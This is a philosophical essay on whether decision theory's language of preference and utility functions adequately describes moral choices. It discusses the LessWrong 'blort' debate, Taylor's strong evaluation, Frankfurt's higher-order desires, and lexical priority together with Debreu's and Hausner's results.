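# Moral Choice and the Language of Preference

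## Three meanings of "preference" and what a utility function represents

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices. Its central concept, which it shares with economics, is preference, a comparative attitude that ranks one option above another. Decision theorists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options she ranks higher. The method applies to any kind of choice. A woman who picks vanilla over chocolate and a woman who refuses a bribe have each, in this vocabulary, acted on a preference, and a utility function records both choices in the same way. Whether this vocabulary leaves something out of the moral case depends on what "preference" means in these disciplines and what the numbers represent.

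Utility numbers once represented amounts of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists mostly agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and they took a person to prefer whatever gave her more of it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such quantities accurately and that social scientists should only make comparisons of more and less. This reversed the order of explanation, so that tea gets a higher utility number because Anna prefers it, whereas earlier economists would have said she prefers tea because it has more utility for her. Elizabeth Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, observes that economists now base their accounts of behaviour, welfare and rationality on the concept of preference.

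### Liking, judging and choosing

In ordinary English, to prefer one thing to another can mean to like it more, to judge it better all things considered, or to be disposed to choose it when both are available. People seldom notice the difference because the three often coincide.

Suppose Ruth has promised to help a colleague move house on Saturday. She would enjoy gardening much more, but she thinks that, all things considered, helping is better. If she helps, her choice follows her judgement rather than her liking. If she gardens and feels bad about it, the reverse is true. She might instead answer e-mail until the van has left, which she neither enjoys nor approves of. If she spends most Saturdays like that, her disposition to choose matches neither her liking nor her judgement. What Ruth prefers therefore depends on whether "prefer" means to enjoy more, to judge better or to be disposed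 to choose.

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Daniel Hausman (2023) argues that economists in practice use a version of the second sense, whatever some of them say. On his account, a preference is an evaluation because it ranks options in a way that influences choice, and it is subjective because it ranks them as the person herself understands them. It is total because it takes in every consideration she finds relevant, including her moral commitments. Everyday speech often leaves those commitments out, as in "I'd prefer to stay at home, but I promised". In Hausman's sense, Ruth's preference already takes her promise into account. He includes commitments because economists predict choices from preferences, beliefs and the constraints on what a person can do, and a commitment that moved people without showing up in any of these would spoil the predictions. A total ranking can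 still be ill-informed, and parts of it can rest on a whim.

Preferences of this kind are also distinct from choices, although some economists have followed Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference in terms of choice. In a case Hausman borrows from Francesco Guala, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. Anyone who inferred his preference from his choice would get it backwards. People also have preferences about things they don't get to decide, such as who wins an election in which they have a single vote.

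The Ruth who stays in the garden against her better judgement is harder for Hausman to explain. One condition he finds in economic theory is that people choose the option they most prefer among those they know to be available. So either her total ranking changed on Saturday morning or the condition failed. Hausman regards such conditions as idealisations, close enough to the truth for someone comparing a short list of cars. In *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, a review of Hausman's book on the subject, Lehtinen (2013) accepts that economists can work with this notion of preference, but notes that it gives them no way to discuss akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. This limitation matters for moral choice because failing to do what one thinks right is an ordinary part of moral life.

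### Preference orderings and ordinal utility

Write A ≽ B for "A ranks at least as high as B". Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B and not B ≽ A. Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A. A ranking counts as a preference ordering if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: for any A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness is more demanding in some senses of "preference" than in others. It holds automatically if preferring is just choosing, because a person who has to choose will choose something, but if preferring is judging, some pairs of options may go unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists require only that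 a person could fill any gaps in her ranking without breaking the other conditions of rationality.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that every improvement is worth some sum of money to her, whatever exchanges she has already made, which is easier to accept for stamps than for promises.

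Now let Ruth rank three ways in which Saturday might turn out for her colleague. In H he has her help. In W he gets a warning in time to find somebody else. In N he waits in vain. She ranks them H ≻ W ≻ N. Here are two utility functions for this ordering:

| Outcome | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| H: he has her help | 3 | 100 |
| W: he gets a warning in time | 2 | 2 |
| N: he waits in vain | 1 | 1 |

A function u represents an ordering when, for every pair of options, u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A ≽ B. Both columns pass this test. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Given such a ranking, we can construct the function by numbering the options from the bottom up and giving ties the same number. Any other numbers in the same order work equally well. The 100 therefore shows only that helping ranks first. It does not mean that Ruth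 values helping fifty times as much as giving a warning, or even that the gap between H and W is wider for her than the gap between W and N. Numbers that convey only order are called ordinal.

Ordinal numbers don't determine which choice is better once there is risk. Suppose Ruth's car is unreliable and her phone is dead. If she sets off, she is equally likely to arrive (H) or to break down on the way, leaving her colleague waiting in vain (N). She can instead use a neighbour's phone now to cancel, which gives W for certain. Averaging the values of H and N in the first column gives setting off a value of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as W. In the second column, the average is 50.5, far above W. A third function, with values of 3 for H, 2.9 for W and 1 for N, represents the same ordering but makes phoning the better choice.

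### Choice under risk and the interval scale

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, developing an idea that Frank Ramsey had had in 1926, solved this problem by asking how people rank gambles. Let {pA, (1 − p)B} stand for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. The theory assumes that a person treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final chances. It then imposes four conditions on her preferences:

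- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her ranking of lotteries is transitive.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p such that {pA, (1 − p)C} ∼ B.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any probability p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ≽ {pB, (1 − p)C}.

Continuity requires that, at some probability of arriving, Ruth would judge setting off and phoning now equally good. Someone who would accept no risk at all of leaving a colleague waiting violates it. Independence requires her to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the move will be cancelled whatever she does, that chance should not affect how she ranks setting off against phoning.

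Suppose that Ruth's point of indifference is three in four: W is exactly as good to her as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of H and a 1/4 chance of N. Set u(N) = 0 and u(H) = 1. Then u(W) = 3/4. The conditions guarantee that this one number will serve in every other gamble as well. Take a lottery with even chances of W and N. By independence, Ruth can swap W for the lottery she finds equally good without changing the rank of the whole. What remains is a lottery between H and N alone, in which the chance of H is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Any lottery over the three outcomes boils down to H and N in this way, and since she prefers H, she ranks the results by their chance of H. That chance is the expected utility of the original lottery, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes with each weighted by its probability:

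EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in general that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. With u′(N) = 1 and u′(H) = 5, the same indifference gives u′(W) = 4. In general, any two functions that represent her preferences in this way are related by u′ = au + b, with a greater than zero. The ratio of the value of H to the value of W differs between the two scales (4/3 on one, 5/4 on the other), so it means nothing. The ratio of differences is the same on both:

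(u(W) − u(N)) / (u(H) − u(W)) = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3

(u′(W) − u′(N)) / (u′(H) − u′(W)) = (4 − 1) / (5 − 4) = 3

Subtracting one utility from another removes b, and dividing one such difference by another removes a. A scale of this type is called an interval scale. Celsius is also an interval scale: the difference between 41 and 43 degrees is the same as the difference between 27 and 29, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. So we can say that in Ruth's choices under risk, the step from waiting in vain to a timely warning counts three times as much as the step from a warning to her help, but we can't infer how many times as good her help is as a warning.

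A utility function does not support comparisons between people either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order and have the same point of indifference. One regards Cardiff as a dream destination and the other as the least bad option, yet the same utility function represents both travellers' preferences.

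Many people violate the independence condition and see nothing wrong with it. The economist Maurice Allais devised the classic case, one version of which uses a hundred numbered tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which ticket 1 pays nothing, 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the other 66 pay $2,400. Many take the certain sum. They then choose again, but with the 66 tickets paying nothing under either option. Many of those who took the certain sum now switch to the option that could pay $2,500. In each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same whichever option a person picks, so the switch violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both choices.

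### What a representation theorem does not establish

The results for ordinal and interval utility are both representation theorems, which prove that any preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some utility function. The description need not match anything in the person. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes taking on Moriarty's beliefs and desires while somehow keeping his old preferences. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they would no longer describe his mind.

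The theorem therefore does not imply that Ruth calculates anything; she may have decided in a second, or from habit. It also does not measure how strongly she feels, since the figure of 3/4 came from an indifference between prospects, and a calm person and an anguished one could both have arrived at it. Nor does it imply that she acts for the sake of utility. Hausman writes that utility "is not an object of desire" and that nobody seeks or accumulates it. If Ruth turns up on Saturday because she gave her word, that remains her reason even when a theorist assigns the outcome a utility of 1.

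One might try to close the gap by letting utility cover everything that motivates a person. Meacham and Weisberg consider shoppers who will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A theorist can always say that such people especially enjoy proportionally large bargains. Utility then becomes whatever remains of preference once belief is removed, and the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial. This is a strong objection for anyone who hopes to infer real degrees of desire from a theorem. It matters much less to an economist who wants only a compact record of how someone ranks things and doesn't claim to describe that person's mind.

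### Four questions about moral choice

Whether a utility function can represent people's moral choices depends on the structure of their moral rankings. The rankings must be complete and transitive and, where there is risk, also continuous and independent. Ruth's ranking meets these conditions because the example was designed so that it would, but rankings based on other moral outlooks may not.

A utility function can represent choices without explaining them. If "she preferred it" means only that she was disposed to choose it, the explanation is empty, and as Hausman remarks, it would be the same for every choice anyone ever made. A preference understood as a judgement that combines with beliefs can explain more, such as why Ruth phones instead of setting off once she learns how bad the car is.

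A representation might explain a choice without capturing the reasons for it. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Paul has made the same promise and ranks the three outcomes, and all lotteries over them, exactly as she does, but only because he is afraid of gossip at work. The same utility function fits them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that expected utility theory cannot describe the reasons behind a preference, and points to a richer framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which preferences depend on the properties a person sees in each option.

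Even where the formal representation is faultless, "preference" may not be a good word for a moral judgement. Hausman's earlier *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* (2011) rejects the ideas that preferences are tastes beyond rational criticism, that they coincide with judgements of self-interest, and that choices can define them. Someone new to economics is likely to associate at least the first two ideas with the word. Hausman thinks that economists may redefine it as they please, provided they are clear about the change and the definition matches their practice. Lehtinen is less comfortable with this. He considers an airline passenger who lowers the window shade out of courtesy, so that the person in the next seat can play a silly computer game, and finds it implausible to say that the passenger preferred to lower it. The two sides agree about which considerations moved the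 passenger, but disagree about whether "preference" is the right concept for them.

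## The objection that grave and trivial choices would differ only in degree

Lehtinen's complaint about the word "preference" concerned a window shade. The word sounds stranger still when the choice is grave. Suppose an engineer turns down a commission to design gas chambers for mass murder and, on her way home, buys strawberry ice cream instead of vanilla. A decision theorist can say that she preferred refusing to designing and strawberry to vanilla, and can place every option on one utility scale. Many people think this makes her refusal look like a very strong taste. Their objection runs as follows:

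1. If one word and one scale cover both choices, the choices differ only in amount. She prefers refusing to designing in the same way as she prefers strawberry to vanilla, only much more.
2. The choices do not differ only in amount.
3. Therefore a vocabulary with one word and one scale misdescribes them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the vocabulary has to reject one of them.

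### The dispute on LessWrong

The comparison between ice cream and gas chambers comes from an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality whose members often discuss ethics in terms of decision theory. One contributor wrote that he would rather eat strawberry ice cream than vanilla and would rather not design more efficient gas chambers, and that for him the two preferences were similar in kind. He agreed that most people hold the preference about gas chambers strongly, and he wanted them to. But he could not see why anyone needed to distinguish moral preferences from the rest.

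To press the point, he invented the category of "blort" preferences, which are easy to describe without the letter s. A preference for vanilla over chocolate is blort, but a preference for strawberry is not. The distinction is clear enough, but nobody has any reason to draw it. He argued that concepts take effort to use, and that people should keep one only if it adds enough clarity to justify the effort. He thought "moral preference" had not yet been shown to do so.

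His main opponent rejected the test. He said that asking what morality is useful for assumes that things matter only as means to something else, whereas morality is already the most important value. He argued that if you suddenly started liking vanilla, nothing important would change, but if you started liking murder, you would become someone your old self would hate. The first contributor took this to mean that moral preferences are the strongly held ones, which would make premise 2 false. His opponent denied this, saying that holding a preference strongly doesn't show that you should hold it, just as believing something fervently doesn't make it true. The first contributor answered that experiments can test beliefs and asked what could test a preference, but they never settled the matter.

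The demand for a use is easier to answer. Suppose a dinner guest doesn't eat meat. If he dislikes the taste, his host can put a little chicken stock in the soup, provided he won't notice it, but she can't if he thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. Both kinds of guest might refuse a steak equally firmly, so the host needs to know more than how firmly he refuses. Knowing whether his preference is blort would not help her.

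Opponents of the blort argument also pointed out that people can reason each other into new moral preferences, as when someone who supports women's rights comes to see that she should support gay rights too. The first contributor suspected that such arguments either correct a factual belief or exploit confusion. He imagined Joe, who designs an elegant gas chamber and hides the plans when a friend points out that somebody might use them. Joe has learned a fact about the world, but what he wants hasn't changed. This account fits Joe but not the example about rights, where the argument may supply no new fact about the consequences of either policy. Someone making that argument asks a person to find a relevant difference between two cases she treats differently, and people rarely ask this of someone who likes strawberry jam but not strawberry ice cream.

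In a related thread, another contributor defended using the word "preference" for both moral values and tastes. He accepted that it suggests the differences between them don't matter, but thought that calling this unfortunate begged the question. People sometimes choose words that ignore a distinction because they believe it ought not to matter. A patient who cares about his doctor's skin colour, but disapproves of caring, might stop mentioning it in order to care less. The contributor also gave the example of his own sexual orientation, which the person he was answering had classed with preferences for ice cream flavours. He would probably have agreed at twenty, when he was single, but at forty, married to a man, he would run from a ray that made him heterosexual. He suggested that if circumstances can move a preference from one class to the other, perhaps all preferences are equally arbitrary,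 and using one word for them conveys a truth.

His marriage shows that a preference can become much more important as a life changes, but not that the difference between morality and taste is arbitrary. Between twenty and forty he married a man whom the ray would injure, and the possibility of injuring someone new is an ordinary reason for a moral question to arise.

### What one word and one scale imply

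The first premise conflates a claim about a word with a claim about a scale. The claim about the word is weak, because things that share a general term can still differ in kind. "Vehicle" covers both bicycles and ferries, which differ in more than size. One of the LessWrong contributors made the same point by comparing preferences to opinions, saying that some preferences can be moral just as some opinions can be true.

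The claim about the scale depends on the type of utility. Suppose the engineer ranks refusing and eating strawberry first, refusing and eating vanilla second, designing and eating strawberry third, and designing and eating vanilla last. Her ranking of the second option above the third shows which consideration prevails when she can't satisfy both, but not by how much. As with Ruth's ranking, any numbers in the right order will represent it. The first premise is about amounts of utility, so it doesn't apply to ordinal utility, which only gives an order.

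Differences in utility become meaningful when risk is involved. Suppose the engineer finds refusing and eating vanilla for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of the worst of the four outcomes and the best outcome otherwise. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, refusing and eating vanilla has a utility of 0.999999. The difference between the flavours is 0.000001, and the difference between refusing and designing, with vanilla either way, is 999,999 times as large.

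The objection is strongest here, because interval utility does compare the sizes of the two differences. But it doesn't follow that they differ only in size. The ratio between them summarises which risks the person choosing would take. Similarly, a kitten can weigh fifty times as much as a letter and still be a different kind of thing. An engineer who would accept no chance of becoming a designer, however small, has a different complaint. She violates continuity, and she objects to any rate at which one concern could be traded for the other.

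In everyday speech, people say "I'd prefer not to" when they could be persuaded, and the phrase suggests that they wouldn't mind much if somebody else went ahead. A newspaper that reported the engineer's refusal in those words would mislead its readers. Economists who explain, as Hausman does, that preferences include moral commitments can avoid misleading their colleagues, but they may still mislead people who pick up the word without the explanation.

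### Moral choices and important choices

The two choices in the example differ in importance as well as in morality, so it is hard to tell which difference people are reacting to. We can separate the two differences with other examples. A promise to return a borrowed pen is a moral matter, but a minor one. A choice between becoming a cellist and an engineer may shape forty years of someone's life without giving anyone a moral complaint, whichever she picks.

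The choice of career matters far more than the choice of ice cream flavour, and that may be almost the only difference between them. The pen matters about as much as the flavour, but if she keeps it, its owner has a complaint and she owes him an apology, while nobody owes an apology for choosing vanilla. This difference remains when the stakes are tiny, so it can't be a difference in the size of the stakes. This supports the second premise and rules out the idea that moral preferences are just the strong ones. It also makes gas chambers a poor example, since much of the shock of the comparison comes from the number of deaths.

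### Would you take the pill?

If grave and trivial choices differ in kind, there should be some way to recognise the difference. One proposal from the LessWrong exchange is to imagine a pill that would remove or reverse a preference, perhaps with a payment for taking it. Most people would let a pill change their favourite ice cream but would refuse one that made them indifferent to murder.

Decision theory predicts this pattern without assuming two kinds of attitude, because a person's reaction to the pill depends on what each preference is about. She judges the pill by the preferences she has now. She wants strawberry for the enjoyment, and after the pill she would enjoy vanilla just as much. In the other case, she wants people not to be murdered, and the pill might turn her into a murderer.

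The pill test also misclassifies some cases. A man who loves his family, philosophy and mountain biking might refuse a pill that replaced these attachments with others, even if it made him happier, but his love of mountain biking is not a moral conviction. Someone else might accept a large enough payment to lose her scruples about borrowed pens, even though those scruples are moral. Another LessWrong contributor thought that people resist changes to their values mostly because they distrust the process, and that they accept gradual change as long as nobody is brainwashing them. If so, some people would refuse the pill because they distrust the method, not because of the values it would change.

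### Reasons that would survive a change of preference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded LessWrong, used a similar pill for another purpose in two dialogues from July 2008, *Is Morality Preference?* and *Is Morality Given?* His character Subhan thinks morality consists of preferences, while Obert thinks what is right doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Yudkowsky disowns both positions. In the first dialogue, they discuss why saying you want a pie seems different from saying you ought to have it. Obert defines a duty as something you must do whether you want to or not. Subhan finds this incoherent, because a brain can't want to do something whether it wants to or not.

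In the second dialogue, Subhan argues that people can ask of any moral standard why they should obey it. Even if they found the standard on a stone tablet or in the structure of logic, obeying it would be their own decision, and so their own preference. Obert answers that his deciding to be moral doesn't show that morality consists of his preferences. He says that a pill that made him want to commit murder would change his preference, but murder would still be wrong.

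Subhan is right that a standard that moves nobody produces no action, but it doesn't follow that the standard consists of the preferences of the people it moves. Similarly, I can sincerely assert only what I believe, but my believing it doesn't make it true. Subhan has a better argument in his Space Cannibals, an alien species that no fact or reasoning could persuade that killing is wrong. Obert insists that they are mistaken but can't say where, beyond guessing that they have "a bad axiom". The case is a problem for Obert's view of what moral truth is, but it doesn't show that people who condemn murder treat their own dislike of it as the justification.

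A contributor to a later LessWrong discussion was asked whether he could imagine preferring to send someone into slavery. He said he easily could. If he imagined himself as a bad person, he might do it to avoid drinking a drop of lemon juice. But he couldn't imagine a world in which slavery was permissible. His critic responded with a case in which aliens will enslave the whole Earth unless he hands over one person. The lemon juice example was meant to show that the wrongness of slavery doesn't depend on his wanting to avoid it. The alien case tests whether the prohibition has exceptions, so it doesn't refute that point.

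We can therefore ask whether the reason for a choice would disappear if the preference did. The engineer would have no reason to order strawberry if she stopped liking it, but, at least as she sees things now, she would have as much reason as before to refuse the commission even if she stopped minding mass murder.

A preference theorist can record this difference by including her future wants in the description of the outcomes. She ranks "likes vanilla and eats vanilla" above "likes vanilla and eats strawberry", so she defers to her later taste over her present one. She ranks "wants to design and refuses" above "wants to design and designs", so her present opposition to gas chambers extends to futures in which she has lost it. The formalism can represent both rankings. But many concerns outside morality also follow the second pattern, so independence from one's own wants distinguishes morality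 from taste in ice cream but not from everything else people care about. A botanist, for example, may want a rare orchid to survive even if she loses interest in orchids.

### Taylor on worthy and base desires

The philosopher Charles Taylor looked for the difference between grave and trivial choices in how people assess their own desires. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he distinguished weak evaluation, in which a person weighs options by what she happens to want, from strong evaluation, in which she judges the desires themselves to be worthy or base, courageous or cowardly. A person evaluates weakly when she chooses between two pastries and strongly when she holds back a spiteful remark because she considers spite beneath her.

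Weak and strong evaluation also differ in why a person gives something up. In weak evaluation, she rejects an option because circumstances prevent her from having everything she wants. The engineer passes over vanilla because she is buying one scoop, and with two she could have both flavours. But more time or money would not let her accept the commission and still keep what she refused it for. If she wants to accept it, she rejects that desire because of the kind of desire it is.

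Taylor warns against treating this as a contrast between quantity and quality. A person may choose between an exhilarating holiday and a relaxing one. The two attract her in different ways, but she needn't think either desire worthier, so her evaluation is still weak. This clarifies the second premise, which requires more than a difference in quality. On Taylor's account, the engineer's refusal differs from the holiday choice because she would think less of herself for wanting the commission.

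Taylor meant strong evaluation to cover more than morality. People can look down on their own taste in music or their own timidity without believing that they have wronged anyone. Strong evaluation also depends on how a person understands her situation. Taylor's example is a man struggling to eat less. He may see giving in as undignified, or he may merely compare the pleasure of eating with the health he would lose. If he would rank the same meals in the same order either way, the same utility function represents him in both cases. Strong evaluation therefore supports the claim that grave and trivial choices differ in kind, and explains why a record of choices may not show the difference.

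### Hanson's moral preferences

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, defends the language of preference against a more general attack by his colleague Tyler Cowen. Cowen argued in *Stubborn Attachments* that "what we want" does not suffice to define the good, because justice and beauty matter too and because people's preferences are often confused or spiteful.

Hanson thinks that Cowen considers the wrong people's preferences. Cowen imagines a group deciding on behalf of others. The group's moral choices may well be paternalistic, and so depend on more than what those people want. But if the choices meet some simple conditions of consistency, they imply a preference ordering that belongs to the group making them. If they don't, Hanson suggests treating them as the product of consistent preferences plus avoidable error. In either case, he says, the group's concepts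 of the good and of justice "are in fact exactly described by our moral preferences". He also claims the practical advantage that people who disagree about morality can use the economist's tools to look for deals that give each side more of what it morally wants.

A judge can have moral preferences without deciding cases by what the parties would like, let alone by what she would enjoy. Hanson's position also doesn't require grave and trivial preferences to differ only in degree, since a preference ordering can rank just and unjust laws as well as flavours.

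But "exactly described" is too strong. The engineer's choices reveal that she ranks refusing above designing and strawberry above vanilla. They don't reveal that only one of these preferences is moral. Hanson identifies moral preferences from choices he already classes as moral, and the consistency conditions play no part in that classification. He also allows for error, and a reader of the post asked whether people can be wrong about the good even when they deliberate as well as they can. They can certainly be wrong about facts, or inconsistent. But if someone is well informed, consistent and cruel, her choices reveal a cruel moral preference, and Hanson's method gives no reason to call it mistaken.

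### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong's *“Moral” as a preference label* offers an account of what the word "moral" adds to a preference. While Armstrong was working on a method for synthesising human preferences, people asked him whether a preference for Abba over Beethoven, or for avocado over sausages, should rank as high as human rights. He answers that of course it shouldn't, but that the designer shouldn't have to build that in by hand, because people already label some of their preferences "moral" and want those to have greater weight. Armstrong considers this a meta-preference, a preference about preferences, rather than a belief that moral preferences should have priority. The extra weight varies from person to person, and some cases are borderline, such as the view that everyone should know their own history.

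Greater weight is an amount, so the degree objection seems to apply at once. As a simple illustration, let M(x) be how well an outcome x satisfies someone's moral preferences and S(x) how well it satisfies the others, and suppose she ranks outcomes by

U(x) = w × M(x) + S(x)

where her meta-preference sets the weight w. If w is 10, a moral improvement of 1 counts exactly as much as a non-moral improvement of 10. Nothing in the final ranking shows which contribution had the label. Any difference in kind has to lie in the meta-preference itself.

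The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of such attitudes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He describes an addict who craves a drug and hates his craving. The man wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt calls the last a second-order volition. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, feels the same pull towards the drug but doesn't care which desire he acts on. The two differ in whether they have a second-order volition, not in how much they want the drug. The unwilling addict's craving may be the strongest thing he feels, and he still opposes it. Amartya Sen later proposed a counterpart for economics, in which people rank whole preference orderings.

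Higher-order preferences can therefore supply a structural difference between choices, but not one that coincides with morality. Frankfurt notes that a second-order volition need not express a moral stance. For example, a child who hates broccoli may wish he liked it because it is good for him. *Sexual [Meta]-Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a preference not to have cyclical preferences among three options, which is only a wish for consistency. One of Armstrong's readers suggested narrowing the class to meta-preferences about how different people's values should fit together, as freedom of speech governs what happens when one person wants to say what another doesn't want to hear. This would exclude the child's wish to like broccoli, but it would still include a dictator's wish that his own preferences count double.

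Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are just desires, so adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without giving it any special authority. If the addict's wish to be rid of his craving should prevail because it is stronger, the difference is again one of degree, and the wish may not even be stronger. If it should prevail because he has a third-order desire in its favour, the same question arises about that desire. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further questions arise at higher levels. But people can be just as decisive about trivial things, so decisiveness doesn't explain why the engineer's refusal differs from a firm resolution to stop eating dessert.

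Taylor took over Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires and added the judgement that some are worthier than others. That judgement explains why the engineer would disown a wish to take the commission even if she felt it strongly, which second-level desires alone do not explain. A thought experiment by the philosopher Catherine Wilson suggests that the judgement doesn't require a belief in objective worth, which many preference theorists would reject. She supposes that nothing is really better or worse than anything else, so that the Holocaust is no more unfortunate than a good harvest. She still has her preferences and goes on admiring some things and deploring others, whereas people who choose strawberry don't usually deplore vanilla.

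## Moral priority and the rates of exchange that utility implies

The engineer who won't accept any risk of designing gas chambers, however small, violates continuity, so expected utility theory can't represent her preferences. Putting killing and ice cream on a single utility scale implies a rate at which a person would trade a risk of killing for a helping of ice cream.

Suppose someone assigns a utility of 0 to vanilla, 1 to chocolate and −1,000,000,000 to an outcome in which she kills a person. She can take vanilla for certain, or she can press a button that makes her a killer with probability p and otherwise gives her chocolate. The expected utility of pressing is

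EU(press) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1,000,000,000) = 1 − 1,000,000,001p

This is greater than 0 whenever p is below about one in a billion, so she presses at those odds. If a billion people with the same utilities pressed at roughly those odds, they would eat nearly a billion chocolate ice creams and could expect about one killing. In this theory, a "difference of degree" between killing and missing out on chocolate means that some chance of killing is small enough for chocolate to outweigh it. If killing has a utility of minus a trillion, the acceptable chance falls to one in a trillion, but it stays above zero for any finite utility.

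The continuity condition makes a rate of exchange between chocolate and killing unavoidable. Suppose someone prefers chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to killing. There must then be some probability q at which she finds vanilla as good as a lottery with a chance q of chocolate and 1 − q of killing. This q can't be 1, because the lottery would then be certain to give her chocolate, which she strictly prefers to vanilla. The lottery therefore carries some chance of killing, and she would accept any smaller chance of killing to get chocolate instead of vanilla.

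Defenders of the theory reply that nearly everyone already accepts such a rate. Anyone who drives to buy ice cream slightly raises the chance that somebody dies on the road, and few people think the trip wrong. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) gives the similar case of a short drive to fetch painkillers for a friend's headache. These examples are a problem for the claim that even the slightest chance of a death matters more than any pleasure, but they don't show that people accept a rate in every case. Someone who accepts a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian by accident may not accept the same chance of committing murder, and she may refuse to commit a certain killing for any number of ice creams. Experiments can show how often people refuse such trades, but a theory of choice still has to represent the refusals.

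### Lexical priority without a single scale

The usual alternative is lexical priority, in which one consideration decides every comparison unless it is tied, as the first letter does when words are put in alphabetical order. In the standard example, preventing one death takes priority over preventing any number of mild headaches. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this principle obviously true, although Alastair Norcross has argued against it. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that lexical views need not involve prohibitions. On the usual reading of John Stuart Mill, for example, intellectual pleasures are better than any quantity of sensory ones, and Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

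Let (x, y) stand for an option, where x measures how well it does on the consideration with priority and y how well it does on everything else. The lexical ordering is then

(x, y) ≽ (x′, y′) if and only if x > x′, or x = x′ and y ≥ y′

Any two pairs can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive, so this is a preference ordering. But the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that if x and y can be any real numbers, no utility function represents it, not even an ordinal one. Suppose, for contradiction, that some function u represents the ordering.

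1. For every real number x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Between these two values there is at least one rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Choose one and call it r(x).
2. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1). The two values for x′ therefore both lie above the two values for x, which means that r(x′) is greater than r(x).
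3. So every real number x has a rational number r(x) of its own.
4. But there are too few rational numbers for this. They can be arranged in a single infinite list, and the real numbers can't. So u does not exist.

The proof needs x to vary continuously. If x only counts killings, so that it can be 0, −1, −2 and so on, then an ordinary function represents the lexical ordering:

u(x, y) = x + y / (2(1 + |y|))

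The second term lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so it can never outweigh one killing. A single scale can therefore represent the rule that no amount of ice cream justifies an act that is certain to kill someone. Debreu's result becomes an obstacle when x is the chance of killing someone, because a chance can be any number between 0 and 1.

In the same year, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out a theory for people whose preferences violate continuity but meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions. It gives each outcome a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single utility. A death might have the vector (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). To evaluate a risky act, we take the expected value of each component and compare the vectors lexically. There are still exchange rates within a component, so a 20% chance of one death is as bad as a 10% chance of two, but there is no rate between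 deaths and headaches.

Hausner's vectors can represent the engineer who would accept no odds. Her ranking is complete and transitive, so she has preferences in the decision theorist's sense, but they don't all fit on a single scale. The objection that "preference" implies a rate of exchange between everything is therefore better directed at the continuity axiom.

### What happens to small risks

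Giving a death a utility of minus infinity would keep a single scale, but every risk of death would then be equally bad. Smith describes a doctor who must choose among three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a tiny fraction of 1%. She should obviously give the third. But any positive fraction of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility and the theory permits her to choose any of them. It also doesn't distinguish one death from two.

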